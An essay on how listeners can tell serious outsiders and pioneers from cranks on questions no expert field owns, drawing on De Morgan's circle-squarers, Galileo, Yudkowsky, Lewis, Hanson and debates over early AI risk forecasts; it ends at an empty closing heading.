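# Telling Pioneers of Neglected Questions from Cranks

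## Unowned questions, serious outsiders and cranks

Telling pioneers from cranks means judging a claim without being able to check the argument for it. A stranger without credentials says that the experts are ignoring something important, and the listener has to decide how much attention the claim deserves. Editors, funders and officials mostly face this problem when they read their mail. Philosophers treat it as part of social epistemology, the study of how people should form beliefs when they depend on what others tell them.

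In Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, the science journalist John Horgan describes the manuscripts that writers on fundamental physics receive from people with no research post who believe they have explained everything. Some are hundreds of pages long. Horgan once sent a joking reply to a man who claimed to have discovered faster-than-light travel, and the man faxed him elaborations for months. After that he threw such letters away. He explains that he could not find the flaws in them or check the mathematics of quantum electrodynamics, the standard theory of how light and matter interact, so he left both jobs to specialists at places like Caltech and Cambridge. He still could not rule out that one of the people whose letters he discarded was a genius.

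His policy works tolerably well in physics, because somebody at Caltech could judge a new theory of light, even if nobody there wants to take the time. Some questions have no established experts who could judge new work on them.

### Questions that belong to nobody

An unowned question is one that no established expert community is responsible for answering or rewarded for answering correctly. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (September 2021) discusses one example, the question of when AI will become powerful enough to change the world beyond recognition. Parts of it fall to AI researchers, neuroscientists, students of animal behaviour, growth economists, historians and philosophers of probability, but no job or credential makes anyone an expert on the whole. Karnofsky thought it a mistake to leave the question to AI researchers alone, because building the most advanced systems is a different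 activity from forecasting. He compared this to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. He was also unsure whether the question suited an academic field, and it seemed to him closer to election forecasting than to political science.

Rejecting an answer that experts have given is different from working on a question they have neglected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, gives a case of each in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He had long thought that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he said so without being an economist. The Bank's governors, who were responsible for monetary policy, held the opposite view. On AI, he recalls that before 2015 many researchers were making systems more capable, but almost nobody was working on alignment, the problem of designing systems whose goals stay safe as their abilities grow, so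 he had no official answer to contradict.

The listener therefore has different evidence in the two cases. When the Bank's governors disagree with a blogger, their disagreement counts against him, and it counts more the better they are at their job. Experts' silence is harder to interpret, because perhaps nobody looked at the question, or perhaps capable people looked, saw nothing worth doing and went back to their own work without writing it down. Yudkowsky raises this second possibility against himself when he asks whether academics would already have been doing alignment research if it had been worth doing. Karnofsky was in a similar position, since no expert consensus either contradicted or supported his forecasts.

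The border between owned and unowned questions is not always sharp, and outsiders have a motive to call a question unowned, because it lets them disregard the people best placed to say they are wrong. Yudkowsky's complaint about the Bank of Japan was partly that its governors earned nothing extra when the economy did well, but poor incentives did not make the question unowned. People also disagree about whether the absence of an owner gives anyone a reason to rely on their own reasoning instead of deferring to experts.

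### Conduct and outcome

The difficulty is much older than AI. In *Budget of Paradoxes*, a collection his widow published in 1872, the London mathematician Augustus De Morgan described the "paradoxers" he had been reading and meeting for more than thirty years. By a paradox he meant anything "apart from general opinion" in its subject, method or conclusion. He intended no insult by the word, and he counted Copernicus and Galileo as paradoxers who needed no entry because everybody knew them. The collection covers 270 publications, according to *De Morgan’s A Budget of Paradoxes* (Rice, 2024). More than fifty came from circle-squarers, who mostly claimed to have found an exact fraction for π, although none exists. De Morgan reckoned that he had also talked to over 150 such discoverers in person.

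The most stubborn of them was James Smith, a retired Liverpool merchant who held that π is exactly 3 1/8. Rice follows the affair from 1859, when Smith published his solution and De Morgan gave it a cool review. De Morgan then tried in private letters to show Smith his mistake, which was to assume the value 3 1/8 at the start and then deduce results that agreed with it. Smith printed the letters without permission. William Rowan Hamilton, one of the leading mathematicians of the day, gave a short proof, using only the first four books of Euclid, that a circle's circumference is longer than 3 1/8 diameters. The British Association for the Advancement of Science refused Smith's paper in 1861, but he kept publishing.

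A crank is someone who holds a radical claim with great confidence and does not respond properly to criticism or contrary evidence. Smith earns the name by what he did with the letters and with Hamilton's proof. A schoolboy who got 3 1/8 from a careless measurement would have the same wrong number and would be no crank at all. De Morgan tells of a working man who had measured a cylinder, found a ratio of about 3.14, and come to London convinced that mathematicians could not manage the circle for practical purposes. For a long time he met every objection with the same two authorities, one of them an Act of Parliament on weights and measures. Then De Morgan showed him a proof sheet that set predicted positions of the planets beside the observed ones, and asked whether people who knew the circle less well than he did could have made such calculations. The man was astonished, and took down the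 titles of some books to read. (A Jesuit from South America made a similar promise. De Morgan saw his circle-squaring book in an advertisement a few days later.)

A serious outsider also lacks standing in the field, but behaves in a way that gives others good reason to examine the claim, whether or not it proves true. A pioneer is a serious outsider whose question or claim was later vindicated, so the label can only be applied in hindsight. A person may be right that a question matters and wrong about the answer. Because "crank" describes conduct and "pioneer" depends on outcome, there are four combinations of conduct and outcome.

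| | The claim proves right | The claim proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Responds properly to criticism** | Pioneer | Serious outsider who was mistaken |
| **Does not respond properly** | Crank who was right by luck | Crank who was wrong |

People tend to forget the top right and bottom left of this table, the mistaken serious outsider and the lucky crank. De Morgan acknowledged the first when he wrote that the paradoxers he could respect, "whether as right or wrong", had all studied their subject before they finished speculating about it. One of Horgan's correspondents could have been the second. He claimed to have predicted a report that neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, travel faster than light. Horgan bet correctly that the report would not hold up, and the physicists later traced the result to faulty equipment. Nothing is known of how the correspondent took criticism, but if he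 had ignored all of it and the measurement had survived, he would have been right without giving anyone a better reason to read his letter.

Real outcomes can also be mixed. *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, which Robert Chambers published anonymously in 1844, argued that species change into other species. De Morgan listed its author among those who deserved no censure, and Rice credits the book with helping to prepare the public for Darwin. Chambers was right that species change, but biologists did not keep his account of how they do.

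A listener who has to decide today can see only the rows of the table. De Morgan's rule for reading them was to ask whether the discoverer had first learned what others had done on the subject, and especially how they had done it. He rejected the argument that an unknown person is unlikely to succeed where Newton failed, since Newton had once been unknown too. He thought the demand for previous knowledge "disposes of twenty-nine cases out of thirty ...", though the figure is rhetorical and he gives no count to support it. The rule is sensible for geometry, where two thousand years of work was available to study. It helps much less with an unowned question, because there is no established field whose literature a newcomer could master, and the relevant knowledge is scattered across half a dozen neighbouring fields.

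### What a listener judges, and what a listener grants

Arguments about outsiders often confuse the person, the claim and the institution that ignored it. Linus Pauling was among the great chemists of the twentieth century, but he spent his final decades insisting, against strong evidence, that massive doses of vitamin C could treat diseases from colds to cancer. Horgan's column in Scientific American also discusses Jim Carter, the owner of a trailer park in Washington State, whose theory explains all of physics with "circlons", springs made of smaller springs. Carter also invented an inflatable bag that the US Navy uses to raise sunken objects. Anyone who judged the two men's claims by their other achievements would have trusted Pauling about vitamin C, and might have given Carter a good deal of credit about matter. Ability in one subject is evidently only weak evidence that a person's claims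 in another are right.

Whether an institution judges well is a separate question from whether its critics are right. If the Bank of Japan's governors had poor incentives, their confidence was weaker evidence, but the bloggers who criticised them still had to be right about monetary policy. Similarly, academic departments could have been bad at noticing dangers from AI even if the people who complained of this were wrong about the dangers.

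The listener can then give the claim a hearing, believe it or act on it. A hearing is the time and effort that others spend examining a claim. It can be reasonable even when the claim is far too improbable to believe, just as a doctor may reasonably order a scan for an illness the patient probably does not have. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish pursuing a theory from accepting it. A scientist can consistently spend a year on an idea while thinking it is probably false. Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise* why the distinction is needed. A new theory is nearly always less well tested than its established rivals, so if scientists worked only on well-supported theories, no new theory could ever gain the support it lacks. Fischer borrows the example of Copernicus from the philosopher Eli Lichtenstein. When Copernicus took up the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, it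 was not yet a complete system, and he and his contemporaries disagreed mainly over which approach would improve with more work.

Hearing an idea out usually takes less than a year, but it still takes effort, as Horgan's fax machine showed. Fischer distinguishes whether a project is worth any effort from whether it is worth more than the alternatives. The second question is harder, because a single strange manuscript may well deserve an hour even when forty are competing for it. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) takes up the philosopher Hasok Chang's image of science setting more places at its table, where somebody still has to decide whom to invite. The paper suggests either setting a benchmark and admitting every idea that meets it, or ranking the ideas that deserve pursuit. De Morgan saved himself effort by no longer talking to circle-squarers at all, though he offered to accept any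 writings that required no answer.

People can also act on a possibility without believing it will happen. Karnofsky put the chance of world-changing AI by 2036 at more than 10%, which is far from believing it would arrive by then. He wanted people to look hard for flaws in the argument and then act on the possibility, because a mature field of experts might take decades to form and agree. He accepted that this carried some risk of self-delusion. He also described the opposing view with some sympathy. On that view, the discussion was small and insular, it looked like a story that clever people were telling themselves about their place in history, and the sensible response was to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts had criticised one another's work and reached a consensus.

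A 10% chance of something enormous justifies a lot of preparation, but the case for acting early is incomplete without support for the 10%. Anyone can make a claim look urgent by describing a bigger disaster. Much of the analysis behind Karnofsky's figure came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he was co-chief executive, though he disclosed the connection and outside specialists had reviewed most of the main reports. On an unowned question, the listener has nobody obvious to ask whether such a figure is sound.

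### The early AI risk advocates

The early AI risk advocates are the people and institutes that argued before 2015 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They reasoned roughly that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and that this process might continue far beyond human ability. Such a machine's goals would not automatically match people's, and a very capable system with the wrong goal could do enormous damage in pursuing it. Since people might get no second chance to correct it, the advocates concluded that work on making it safe had to start well before anyone knew how to build it.

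The advocates had very different backgrounds. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 he described an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines, and wrote that the first of them would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 and made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky was self-taught and had no high-school diploma or degree. In 2000, aged twenty, he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which belonged to no university. He at first wanted to speed up the development of superhuman AI, but within a few years he came to see it as a danger. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute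 (MIRI) in 2013.

A listener in 2010 who judged this group by standing alone would have given Good a respectful hearing and dismissed Yudkowsky, though their claims overlapped a great deal. Even Good's and Bostrom's standing was not quite the relevant kind, since Good's was in mathematics and statistics and Bostrom's was in philosophy. None of these fields had taken charge of the question, nor had computer science, and when a question is unowned, even professors who work on it are to some extent outsiders.

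So the listener needs other signs. A marker is a feature that a non-expert can observe and that, if it works, is more common among serious outsiders than among cranks. Published lists of crank signs offer dozens of candidates. Four others bear more directly on the AI case: whether the outsiders engage with their critics, whether they make quantitative claims that could be proved wrong, how accurate their earlier predictions were, and whether they have recruited mainstream researchers. A listener with no training in the subject can at least begin to look for all four.

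## Does a license for independent judgment also license cranks?

An outsider who works on an unowned question has an easy reply to anyone who asks about credentials: there is nobody to defer to. By giving it, the outsider claims a license for independent judgment, a reason that entitles someone to rely on their own reasoning on a question instead of deferring to experts. In steps, the argument is this:

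1. People should defer to a community that reliably finds the answers to a given kind of question, and only to such a community.
2. No such community exists for this question.
3. So people may rely on their own judgment about it.

The conclusion depends on the word "only". Without it, one might still owe some deference to other people, such as specialists in neighbouring fields or friends who have thought about it just as hard. The second premise can be true because nobody is working on the question, or because a community is working on it badly, as Yudkowsky believed the Bank of Japan was.

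According to the symmetry objection, James Smith could have used the same argument to defend his value of π. He would only have had to believe that mathematicians were unreliable about circles, and in his view they had just rejected an obvious truth. A crank can believe that the experts are unreliable as sincerely as a pioneer can, so if sincere belief is enough to earn a license for independent judgment, the license covers both crankery and serious work.

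A defender can answer that the argument licenses only people for whom the second premise is true, not everyone who believes it. The premise was false in Smith's case, because mathematicians were very reliable about circles, so he would have misapplied a sound rule. That is correct, but people can only apply a rule through their own beliefs about whether its conditions hold. Smith would have gone on publishing even if he had applied this one as carefully as he could. The dispute is therefore about whether people can tell when an expert community is missing or failing, and how anyone else could check.

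### Evidence and standing

In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) has a character called Pat Modesto raise the symmetry objection. The piece is an invented conversation, set in 2010, between Pat, Yudkowsky as he was that year, and a masked stranger who is plainly Yudkowsky from 2014. The younger Yudkowsky has started a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction meant to teach readers to reason better. He gives himself about a 10% chance of extraordinary success, which includes having the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on the site that hosts it.

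Pat thinks 0.1% would be a generous estimate of Yudkowsky's chance of writing the best story. He dismisses 90% of the stories as rubbish and 90% of the rest as uninspired, which leaves about 5,000 serious competitors. He allows that Yudkowsky might get into the top tenth of those, which would give him a one in 500 chance of being the best. Pat halves this because other sites have better stories. He asks what Yudkowsky has already written that would justify a figure a hundred times higher.

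Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He thinks Pat wants him to prove that he already has enough standing to attempt something so ambitious. He also thinks standing is a poor guide to how the attempt will go. The stranger points out that Pat's estimates closely follow each writer's reputation among fans. Pat would give a well-known fan author one chance in ten without hearing anything about the plot.

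Some of Pat's questions are fairer than that. He asks whether Yudkowsky has consulted any of the leading authors, which he has not, and is appalled to learn that Yudkowsky hasn't read books four to six of the original series. De Morgan would have asked something similar. Yudkowsky replies that he has read the best of the earlier fan fiction and looks up facts when he needs them. He distinguishes reading to gain the knowledge a job requires from reading to show respect for a field. The distinction is a good one, but an outsider who has skipped the reading will always be tempted to say it was only the kind that shows respect.

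Pat's best argument compares Yudkowsky to crackpots. Yudkowsky admits he cannot communicate most of his reasons because the book does not exist yet, and Pat answers that people with bad physics theories also find they cannot convince anyone. Yudkowsky objects that nobody could meet Pat's standard in advance, including the person who eventually writes the most reviewed story. If everyone fails a test, whether or not they later succeed, failing it is no evidence either way. Pat replies that no lottery ticket buyer could satisfy him beforehand either, not even the winner, and he would still be right to give each of them a tiny chance of winning.

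Both points are sound, but a test that everybody fails should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate of the outsider, and for an unknown outsider that estimate was low to begin with. Yudkowsky reports that the story did succeed on the scale described, but he chose the example after he knew that. A crank who believed he was writing a masterpiece could have had much the same conversation with Pat in 2010.

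### Can a rule be sound if cranks misuse it?

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* contains a more general reply. Flon's law, a saying among programmers, holds that there will never be a programming language in which it is the least bit difficult to write bad code. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of rules of reasoning expressed in ordinary words. People can misuse any of them, including the rule to defer to experts, since a believer can always name his own priesthood as the true experts on God. The objection that a crank could say the same thing therefore applies to every such rule.

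Yudkowsky also tries to state the principle behind the objection exactly. Many people who think they reason better than average are wrong, and most of those who are wrong think they are exceptions. Under this principle, everyone who thinks they reason better than average should assume the average reliability of that whole group and disregard any further evidence about whether they are right. His counterexample is dreaming. Dreamers usually think they are awake, and people are asleep for about a third of their lives, so someone who followed the principle would have to believe, in the middle of the working day, that there was a 33% chance they were dreaming.

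The example does refute the principle in that strict form. People who are awake have evidence that they are awake, and they may use it even though a dreamer who reasoned the same way would be wrong. But that evidence is overwhelming, and an outsider with a theory about money or machines seldom has anything comparable. The critic wanted to know whether the outsider has any evidence that sets him apart from the cranks, and the example doesn't settle that.

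### "How are you better?"

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* makes the most thorough case for deference. Epistemic modesty is the view that people's beliefs should follow the balance of expert or peer opinion rather than their own impression of the arguments. Lewis holds a strong version, in which people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally capable person.

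He argues from a simple case. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, and they have told each other everything they know about one particular tree. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. A bystander who knows only these numbers, and that the two are equally reliable, should say 60%. Over ten thousand such arguments the bystander would do better by splitting the difference than by always siding with Adam or always with Beatrice. Adam knows everything the bystander knows about their reliability, so he should say 60% too, and the fact that one of the two opinions is his own gives him no reason to favour it. With more people the advantage grows. If their errors are independent and scattered evenly around the truth, the average of a hundred guesses has about a tenth of the typical error of a single guess. (Errors that everybody shares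 do not cancel, which matters when a whole field has the same blind spot.)

Lewis asks anyone who claims that the experts have failed, "How are you better?" This question exposes a weakness in the license argument. The second premise compares a community with a fixed standard of reliability, but the outsider has to decide whether the community is more reliable than he is. A field can fall well short of the standard and still be much more reliable than he is. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics as well, and the professionals at least know more. Drug companies want evidence that sells their products, but that evidence is easier to get when the drug works. Even if the outsider showed that a whole profession was hopeless, he might find other outsiders who had thought hard about the question and disagreed with him. Lewis adds that most crackpots have a story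 about why the mainstream persecutes them, so having one does little to distinguish anyone from a crackpot.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this. *Inadequate Equilibria* warns against sloppy cynicism. American babies were dying of liver damage while a safer intravenous food called Omegaven was illegal to sell across state lines, and Yudkowsky blames a combination of bad incentives. A cynic could offer the simpler explanation that parents don't care much about newborn babies. If that were true, few parents would go to extraordinary lengths to save them, but some drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven from Boston Children's Hospital. Someone who never makes checks like this will find a broken institution every time he looks for one, so his finding one is not evidence that it is broken. Yudkowsky saw the same fault in Pat's test, which always gives the same result.

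In his own experience, medical staff sometimes knew better than he did and sometimes didn't. He once feared that a girlfriend was having a stroke when she was having her first migraine, and he expects that every nurse they spoke to knew this. A dermatologist treated him for eczema, but eight years later he worked out from the internet that the problem was probably a fungus and got rid of it with an imported shampoo. He concluded that he could not trust either his doctors or himself without checking. He also lost $25 betting that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, because he had underrated their field.

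The two men disagree less about principle than about how well people can tell where institutions fail. Yudkowsky thinks a person can learn to do this by practicing and checking results. Lewis says he has looked at the people with the best reputations for this skill and does not see it in them. He calls them "epistemic venture capitalists", whose bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. Neither man counts cases, so both views are impressions.

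Lewis has difficulties of his own in deciding whose opinions to follow. Most people believe in God, most philosophers do not, and most philosophers of religion do. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, after discounting the general public because people do not form this belief independently, and the philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are his own, and he concedes that such weighing starts to look like the inside reasoning he wanted to avoid. He also exempts modesty itself from the rule, since only a minority of the people he would consult on how to handle disagreement share his view of it. Apparently nobody can defer completely, because everyone has to use some of their own judgment about whom to trust.

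That is a much smaller license than the one a circle-squarer needs. Yudkowsky compares it to picking which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning the race. His opinion about the Bank of Japan needed only this smaller license, because he took it from the economist Scott Sumner. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Sumner is more modest than Yudkowsky. He writes that he argues for his own theory because someone has to push the profession towards the truth, but that if he were made dictator he ought to carry out the consensus policy.

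### What a missing owner does to the odds

The disagreement about failing institutions does not address questions that no institution has examined. In *Hero Licensing*, a second critic, Maude Stevens, argues that if AI alignment were as important as Yudkowsky says, he would not be one of the few people working on it. When Pat suggests that academics may find it hard to get grants for such work, she answers that the grant-makers must have recognised that it was not a priority.

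Yudkowsky asks in reply which grant-maker earns less if the problem is both important and neglected. If none does, the neglect needs no special explanation. He also asks where the funders' analysis is. Researchers talked about self-improving machines over coffee, and the most widely used undergraduate AI textbook discussed the issue, but he knew of no papers in which funders had weighed the problem and set it aside. Maude therefore has to suppose that the funders all considered it, reached the same conclusion, and left no record.

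This reply to Maude is good but limited. Suppose a listener would give a strange claim a 1% chance before hearing what any expert thinks. If competent experts examined such claims, they might reject 95% of the false ones and, by mistake, 20% of the true ones. Their rejection would then lower the chance to about 0.2%. If the experts would have ignored the claim whether it was true or false, their silence is equally likely either way, so the chance stays at 1%. Maude's suspicion fits a case between these two. If experts would have taken up a true claim of this kind half the time and a false one never, their silence roughly halves the chance, to 0.5%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the chance never rises above 1%, because the lack of an owner removes a piece of evidence against the claim without adding any for it.

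Known biases in how people choose topics can support the claim that a question deserves more attention. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has argued with Yudkowsky about these matters for years, bases his advice in *Prefer Contrarian Questions* on such biases. Academics crowd around topics that colleagues have recently published on and favour those that let them show off difficult methods. Popular writers favour topics that are easy to explain and that flatter their readers. These biases are familiar enough that most people, after some discussion, will accept that an important subject could be neglected. Hanson therefore recommends being contrarian about questions but conventional about answers. He says someone with an unusual question should apply standard assumptions and methods to it, and should take critics very seriously even when those critics have studied it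 much less. His example is his own work on brain emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, which applies ordinary methods to an odd topic.

The advice is harder to follow where no standard method gives an answer. It also helps distinguish the claim that a question is neglected from claims about its answer, which discussions of AI risk often confuse. Before 2015, anyone could count the people studying whether advanced AI would be safe, and so check the claim that almost nobody was. The claim that advanced AI would probably go very badly needed its own arguments.

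### Who would the experts be?

In *Is my view contrarian?*, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, tried to find out whether his pessimism about AI put him at odds with the experts. He could not say who the experts were. A survey of the hundred most cited authors in AI suggested that he disagreed with them somewhat, though his impression was that such people knew current methods well and had seldom thought much about long-term effects. He would have preferred to survey experts on the impact of AI, but no credential identifies them.

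The best candidates, including himself, were what he calls scholastic experts. They knew the arguments on the subject but had not shown that they could predict the long-term results of AI better than other people, or even that they were unusually good at predicting politics and technology a few years ahead. There was also a selection effect, because people who expect very advanced AI soon are more likely to build a career around it, just as most scholars of the arguments for God's existence believed in God before they studied the arguments. The same presumably holds for people who think AI is dangerous, since someone who thinks it is harmless has little reason to specialise in its risks.

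Polling more people does not solve this problem. Muehlhauser cites two polls in which people at conferences on the foundations of quantum physics answered the same question about when to expect a useful quantum computer. At a conference in 2011, 42% chose 10 to 25 years and nobody chose 50 to 100 years. At a different conference two years later, 22% chose the earlier range and 21% chose the later one. He also considers asking what a broad group of generally trustworthy people would think if they had his evidence, but he then has to decide who is trustworthy and guess what they would conclude. In practice, when he can't find an obvious group of experts, he gives up on deciding whether his view is contrarian and stays very uncertain about it.

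In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why the search is circular. A cognitive island is a subject in which it takes expertise to recognise an expert. A subject is an island when people without expertise in it have no way to test for that expertise, and it has no link to another subject that does have such a test. A newcomer needs a good teacher to become competent, but must already be competent to choose one.

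Astronomy is not an island, because even De Morgan's working man could compare the predicted positions of the planets with the observed ones. Morality and art are more plausible islands. Nguyen describes how people there can fall into a runaway echo chamber, in which those with poor judgment choose poor experts who then reinforce that judgment, though he does not conclude that expert advice is useless in such domains.

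Whether a question has an established field is separate from whether outsiders can check the answers. Moral philosophy has plenty of professors but few such checks. Yudkowsky treated his partner's winter depression by filling the house with light bulbs, using far more light than he thought researchers had tried. One patient proves little, but anyone could ask whether she felt better. Before 2015, claims about the danger from advanced AI were much harder to check. The event that would show who understood the danger had not happened, and a catastrophe would come too late to be a useful test. Newcomers who found the pessimists persuasive would naturally learn from them what a good argument on the subject looked like, while those who found them silly would learn from other skeptics. Outsiders could at least check the parts of the question connected to subjects with better tests, such as neuroscience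 and economics.

### Checks that do not depend on feeling justified

If cranks and pioneers feel equally justified, anyone who uses the license needs a test they could fail. In *Contrarian Excuses*, Hanson says that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones. He thinks honest contrarians should admit that a neutral outsider will start from that assumption, even if a claim is still likely enough to deserve a hearing. He then discusses four common excuses for not admitting this, including the appeal to Galileo and the complaint that experts are biased. He agrees that experts are biased, but says that contrarians have at least as many biases and that feeling less biased does not make them so.

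The other two excuses are especially tempting on an unowned question. Contrarians often point out that they have written far more in support of their view than anyone has written against it. But advocates nearly always write more than critics, who have other things to do, so a crank can meet this standard just by writing enough. Contrarians also say that few people who have studied their arguments in detail disagree with them. But most doubters stop reading early, and if some do finish, the advocates can produce more material or complain that these critics know too little mathematics or sociology. On an unowned question, the advocates are usually the people who have studied it most, so both statements may be true and still be very weak evidence that the advocates are right. Hanson wants strong outside indicators, which are features that correlate with contrarians being right and that people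 can see without accepting the argument. He does not say in the piece what they are.

Lewis suggests that people who believe they have seen something the experts missed should publish it and see whether informed people change their minds. If they do, the evidence was as strong as it seemed, and if they hardly change their views, it was probably weaker. In a footnote, he describes a version in which a contrarian and a sceptic agree to pay an expert to read the contrarian's work. If the expert is persuaded, the sceptic pays the fee, and otherwise the contrarian does. This is appealing because the contrarian has to say beforehand what would count as losing, which a crank is unlikely to want to do.

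The bet needs an expert whom both sides accept, and on an unowned question there may be none. Lewis faced this problem when he estimated how much healthy life a doctor adds over a career. He may have been the world's leading authority on the question because nobody else had really looked. He compared his answer with the broader consensus that medicine played a minor part in improving human health, and it fitted. He also asked himself whether a crowd of reasonable people would accept his methods, decided that many would be sceptical, and became less confident. Consulting a neighbouring field is a real check, but imagining critics is a much weaker one because it yields only the objections one can already think of.

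Yudkowsky limits how often a person should expect to improve on what civilisation knows. He thinks a realistic lifetime contains between zero and two chances to do so substantially, each after years of work. A few people will have as many as ten, and anyone who counts more than ten is a crackpot. These numbers are guesses, but a friend could still keep the count, and someone who claims to have overturned physics, nutrition and monetary theory has clearly exceeded a realistic number.

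Lewis also proposes keeping two probabilities for a claim, one based on one's own judgment and another that takes everybody else's opinion into account. An outsider can then argue hard for a claim, and spend years on it, while admitting that it is probably wrong. This means much less depends on the license, because nobody needs permission to investigate something, and the symmetry objection is strongest when outsiders ask others to believe them or to act.

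### Acting without a consensus

Karnofsky admitted that the discussion was insular, but he still called for action and gave three reasons for not waiting until a mature field existed. The first was that time might be short. He thought transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future, might arrive like a slower and more serious version of the Covid-19 pandemic, with warning signs that anyone who looked could see but that didn't fit the patterns institutions usually handle.

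The second reason was that publicity might be the best way to find out if he was wrong. He and his colleagues first talked to AI researchers and economists, but their own arguments were too vague for anyone to refute. So they wrote technical reports and commissioned outside specialists to review them. If the people with the devastating objections were ignoring the subject because it sounded silly, making it better known might get them to voice those objections.

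Karnofsky's third reason was that always demanding a robust consensus more or less guarantees being late to any important new problem. This is true, but it addresses only the mistake of acting too late. A policy of acting early on true warnings will also mean acting on false ones, and he does not estimate how many.

The reviews were a serious attempt at an independent check. Machine-learning researchers reviewed the report that estimated when training a brain-sized AI model would become affordable, and economists reviewed the one on explosive growth. Specialists in probability and uncertainty reviewed a third report, which used little more than how long and how hard people had been trying to build such AI. Hanson was one of its reviewers. The report on how much computation the brain performs relied on more than twenty conversations with experts. Nobody reviewed the reports on past AI forecasts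 and on the long-run path of economic growth, though much of the second report's analysis reappears in the explosive growth report.

Karnofsky says that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but that none of the disagreements seemed to show that a report contradicted a clear consensus. That test is easy to pass on a question with no consensus. He came out of the process more convinced, as a crank might, so the reviews count for more than his reaction to them.

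Simon and Vasco's *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* (2022) is a constructive critique of the essay. They fitted probability curves in several ways to the three sources that gave numerical forecasts (two of the reports and a survey of AI researchers) and compared the results with Karnofsky's figures.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky | Range of Simon and Vasco's curves |
|---|---|---|
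| 2036 | more than 10% | 8–25% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 11–42% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 18–80% |

His figure for 2060 is above their whole range. They accepted it partly because they had fitted the curves to the forecasts for 2036 and 2100 and trusted the curves less between those years. They also judged his forecasts reasonable overall. They complained that he had not explained how much weight he gave each source, and noted that six of the nine pieces he relied on came from his own organisation.

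Their exercise tested whether his forecast followed from its sources, not whether the sources were right. Simon and Vasco also judged the reviewers credible without analysing what the reviewers had written. By the pair's own descriptions, the six named reviewers of the report on brain-sized models included a member of DeepMind's safety team, a researcher with a grant for AI safety work, and a fellow of the institute that Bostrom founded. This is the circle that Nguyen describes, because the people who knew enough to judge the work had mostly learned the subject from those who already took it seriously. The reviews could still be right, and these reviewers may have been the best qualified to write them.

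## The Galileo gambit and the odds that a rejected outsider is right

An outsider who cannot find a suitable expert has to rely on the reactions of whoever has heard the claim. Those reactions are often rude, and some outsiders treat the rudeness as evidence in their favour. The Galileo gambit is the inference that a claim is probably right because it is ridiculed or rejected, as the claims of vindicated rebels once were. Hanson discussed this excuse, among others, in *Contrarian Excuses*.

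Logically Fallacious' *Galileo Fallacy* describes an argument in which someone whose claim is ridiculed replies that people once ridiculed a different claim that turned out to be right. They conclude that their own claim is true, or at least deserves more credibility. The two claims have only the ridicule in common, so it doesn't follow that the new one is true. Whether it deserves more credibility is less clear, because ridicule could be weak evidence for a claim without proving it.

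The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the best-known reply in *Broca's Brain* (1979). He wrote that people laughed at some geniuses, but that this doesn't make everyone they laugh at a genius. They laughed at Columbus, at the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and at the Wright brothers. "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." The line often circulates with Galileo in it, as in the physicist Ted Bunn's *They laughed at Galileo*. Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* reproduces the passage from the book, and it doesn't mention Galileo.

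Sagan's reply is compatible with a more modest claim: experts have rejected true claims before, so a listener who knows only that they rejected this one cannot be certain that it is false. An outsider may fairly say so to anyone who treats laughter as a refutation. But James Smith could have made the same point about his incorrect value of π, so it does not show that the outsider is right.

### Why Galileo is a poor model

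Galileo was an established academic, not an outsider. He had been professor of mathematics at Padua for seventeen years when he used a telescope to discover four moons orbiting Jupiter in January 1610. Later that year he saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's and concluded that it orbits the Sun. Other people could check these observations, and in 1611 the Jesuit astronomers of the Roman College confirmed them, although they did not want to embarrass the Church. The neurologist Steven Novella (2012), in *Galileo Syndrome and the Principle of Exclusion*, describes showing Jupiter and Venus to his daughters.

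Novella objects to the comparison mainly because Galileo's persecutors were churchmen defending scripture. The Pope had ordered Galileo not to defend the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. In 1632 he published a dialogue defending it, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Novella sees no meaningful analogy between this and scientists criticising someone's ideas on scientific grounds.

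That is a little too simple, because Galileo's fellow astronomers also had a scientific objection, as Novella himself explains. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them shift. (The stars are much farther away than anyone then supposed, and astronomers did not measure the shift until the 1830s.) The phases of Venus also fitted a rival system, Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. A fair-minded astronomer in 1632 could have accepted everything Galileo saw and still doubted that the Earth moved. Galileo did meet with scientific rejection, but unlike the typical person who uses the gambit, he had observations that convinced people who disliked his conclusion.

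Bunn doubts that there are many better models. He thinks lone geniuses almost never overthrow the experts after years of ridicule. Physicists took Einstein seriously almost at once. The only modern candidate Bunn can think of is Alfred Wegener, who proposed that the continents drift, though Bunn admits he knows almost nothing about that history. A reader of his post suggested another candidate, the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Logically Fallacious claims there are millions of cranks for each Galileo, but gives no count.

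### What ridicule does to the odds

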